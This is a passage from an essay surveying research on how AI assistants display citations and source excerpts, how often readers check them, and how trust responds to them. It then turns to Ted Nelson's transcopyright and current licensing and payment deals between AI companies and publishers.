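Small studies of what readers want favor a compact display. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about designs for showing sources. The users wanted excerpts, because with a bare link they had to find the relevant words themselves, and they tended to prefer text that dropped down within the conversation over a pop-up. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 28 of 203 participants in a study of peer review asked for help with cross-references, such as a pop-up card or a sidebar. These preferences don't settle which design works best,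 but none of them requires drawing lines across the screen.

### How often readers check

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verify some answers but not all, 39 said they never do, and 14 said they always do.

Browsing records suggest that people seldom open the pages cited in AI answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was an overview, compared with 15% when there was none. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview (26% compared with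 16%).

The researchers reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced overviews, so some pages may have differed from what people saw. They also counted clicks only on the first three sources. But these problems probably don't explain a click rate as low as 1%. A better reason for not clicking is that many searches are trivial, and nobody needs to verify every answer.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students had a reason to check sources because they were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. The sample is tiny and the systems date from July 2025, but the students hovered more than they clicked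 on every system. This supports Gwern's view that readers will look at a source more often if they don't have to leave the page.

### Trust in citations nobody opened

Seeing a citation may influence readers even if they don't check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the real citations with links taken at random from other people's questions.

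Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although valid links increased trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking only meant hovering over a number to see a web address. When participants checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 out of 10, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Seeing an irrelevant address may remove the citation's effect on trust, but people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check.

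Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that references increased people's trust in an AI answer and their willingness to share it, and that invalid references did so as much as valid ones. They showed 4,927 American adults the text of real Google AI Overviews on nine public issues, such as inflation and gun control. Some people saw no references, some saw valid ones, and some saw references that were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. The invalid links may have looked plausible, while a random link in the study by Ding and colleagues could lead to a page on an unrelated subject.

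The effect on trust may also be small. When Li and Aral looked at each of the nine issues separately, they found a significant increase in trust for only three. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues showed screenshots of correct and incorrect answers about plant care, physics and a blood pressure drug. Some answers had source icons beneath them, some had confidence ratings, and some had neither. The icons made little difference, and the effects of both icons and ratings disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

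Without that information, people were bad at judging the answers. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of incorrect ones at 3.63. One of the incorrect answers advised watering a snake plant every day. Participants saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources, so the experiment tested the effect of the source label alone.

### Putting the passage on the screen

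Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested whether showing the source text itself helps. They asked 162 people to mark 15 statements as correct or incorrect. An AI had extracted the statements from three articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the statement, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

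| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Statements accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong statements accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Correct statements rejected (calculated) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

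The last two rows follow from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the statements were false. A group that accepts a share s of all statements and judges a share r correctly accepts (s − r + 0.3)/0.6 of the false ones. The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but their mistakes did. People who read an AI's explanation accepted most of the false statements, while people who read the source's own paragraphs caught the most errors but rejected more true statements.

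The paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per judgment, but they worked less well for complicated statements. When a statement was a list or a summary, readers of the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over readers of the paragraphs was not statistically significant. Readers of the paragraphs could not open the article, as Nelson's design would have allowed. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the results, and explanations might mislead professional fact-checkers less easily.

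The colored bands in Nelson's display could mislead readers too. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight facts in a question and use matching highlights in the answer. The highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognize correct answers, but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones. The experiment did not use retrieved documents, but a band joining a claim to a source passage could have the same effect, especially if the passage doesn't support the claim.

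*Attribution Gradients* describes a display that combines Gwern's gradual zooming with Nelson's second window. When a reader clicks on a sentence in an answer, software splits it into separate claims. Under each claim, the reader sees excerpts from the cited papers, sorted by whether they support or contradict it. Clicking on an excerpt opens the paper in a side panel, with the passage highlighted. If the excerpt cites another paper for the evidence, the reader can expand it to see passages from that paper. The display therefore preserves both steps in a chain of quotation, whereas Xanadu's addresses lead straight to the original author.

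Fifteen graduate and medical students used this display and a tool for asking questions about the same papers, with ten minutes for each. They then rewrote a claim from memory to fit the evidence. A judge who did not know which one they had used graded the rewritten claims 4.00 on average with the new display and 2.87 with the other tool. Only seven of the 15 students opened the contradicting excerpts. The students were experienced readers of scientific papers who had agreed to spend ten minutes on a single claim, so the result shows how a good display can help people who already want to check.

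The most promising design for ordinary users is therefore probably a short excerpt that opens next to the claim, with the full source one click away. Showing the excerpt by default might reach more readers, but it would also put more of other people's text into the answer.

### Transcopyright

Showing a source at length usually means copying it, which may require permission under copyright law. Nelson's solution is a license he calls transcopyright. A rightsholder who accepts it gives everyone permission in advance to quote any amount in online documents. In return, every excerpt must stay connected to the original, so readers can always go from the quotation to its context.

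The content list makes this workable. An author can publish it freely because it contains pointers to the quoted words, not the words themselves. The reader's software then requests the words from the rightsholder or someone the rightsholder has appointed. Rightsholders can charge for supplying them. Nelson thought the charge should be small and proportional to the length of the excerpt, and that readers should be able to set a limit, such as one cent, below which their software pays without asking. His example is a film review that includes favorite scenes, from which viewers can continue into the film.

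The project built parts of this system. Andrew Pam wrote a working prototype of the payment software in 1996, and a team at Keio University built an experimental server for publishing by reference. In 1998 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, adopted an interim policy that borrowed the idea. The policy gave free permission to link to the society's papers or parts of them, and promised a way from each part back to the whole. Nelson noted that it did not grant the permission he cared about most, to republish the material by reference.

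*Transclusion and Transcopyright Dreams*, an illustrated web essay, suggests giving a small share of each payment to the person who quoted the passage, as a reward for finding it. It also warns that people would abuse a system that let anyone connect an excerpt to their own material and have the connection appear on the original page. Site owners would need a way to hide or disable these connections.

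Gwern thinks the plan was hopeless, writing that "of course copyright holders would refuse to comply with any of this". He argues that it would upset their existing business models and contracts, and that a few holdouts could stall the whole arrangement. Holdouts are less of a problem than he suggests, because transcopyright is voluntary and a publisher who refuses doesn't prevent others from joining. Refusals would still leave gaps that matter to an AI company, since the publishers with the most valuable material have the most to lose. The news sites that block web archives show how little many publishers want to give permission in advance.

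Small payments may also earn authors too little. If Nelson's article cost one cent per 10,000 characters, the 65-character clause about August 1999 would cost 0.0065 cents, and a million answers that quoted it would earn him $65. An answer that paraphrased the clause would earn him nothing, although its readers would learn the same fact.

### Permission and payment now

Without a license like Nelson's, AI companies have to decide how much they can quote. American law sets no word limit for fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. A 2019 European Union directive gives press publishers rights over the online use of their articles but exempts links and "very short extracts", which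 it does not define. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable after ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from nine German songs.

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so a company that wants to reduce its legal risk will tell its assistant to quote little and paraphrase the rest. Paraphrasing still carries some risk. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed news publishers to pursue a claim that Cohere's summaries followed their articles closely enough to infringe copyright.

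Some companies have bought permission to quote publishers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with *The Washington Post* lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links to the newspaper's reporting. Amazon's agreement with *The New York Times*, from the same year, covers summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa, as well as the training of Amazon's models. Like transcopyright, these deals give permission in advance, so no one has to ask for each passage. But each deal applies to only one AI company, the terms are mostly private, and a small website has little chance of negotiating one.

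Newer schemes try to reach more publishers. In July 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge AI crawlers for each page fetched. In August, Perplexity announced a $42.5 million fund for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from a new subscription. Each publisher's share depends on how often people visit its pages, Perplexity's search cites them or Perplexity's AI agents use them. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched that September, lets a website publish license terms that software can read. A site can ask for attribution alone, or for payment each time a crawler fetches a page or an AI uses it in an answer. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how AI products use their content.

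These arrangements give AI companies different reasons to quote or paraphrase:

| What the company pays for | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it relies on exceptions to copyright | Favors paraphrase, because long quotations are riskier |
| A contract covering quotations and summaries | Little reason to prefer either within the agreed limits |
| Each page fetched | Neutral, because the price is the same however the answer uses the page |
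| Each citation | Rewards publishers for being cited, whether or not the answer shows their words |
| Each answer that uses the content | Neutral in principle, but someone has to establish that an answer used it |
| Each character displayed, as Nelson proposed | Favors paraphrase, which costs nothing |

The unpaid version of transcopyright would encourage quotation, because a company could show as much of the source as a reader needed. The paid version would work against Nelson's aim, because a company could avoid the charge by having its model reword the passage. Charging for every answer that uses a page would remove this incentive to paraphrase, but paraphrases are hard to trace, so the publisher would have to rely on the company's logs.

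Publishers could encourage quotation by charging a flat fee per page and discounting it when the answer displays the passage with a working connection to the original. Software could check whether an answer qualified for the discount. A publisher that depends on subscriptions or advertising might still refuse, because a reader who sees the best paragraph in the answer has less reason to visit the site.
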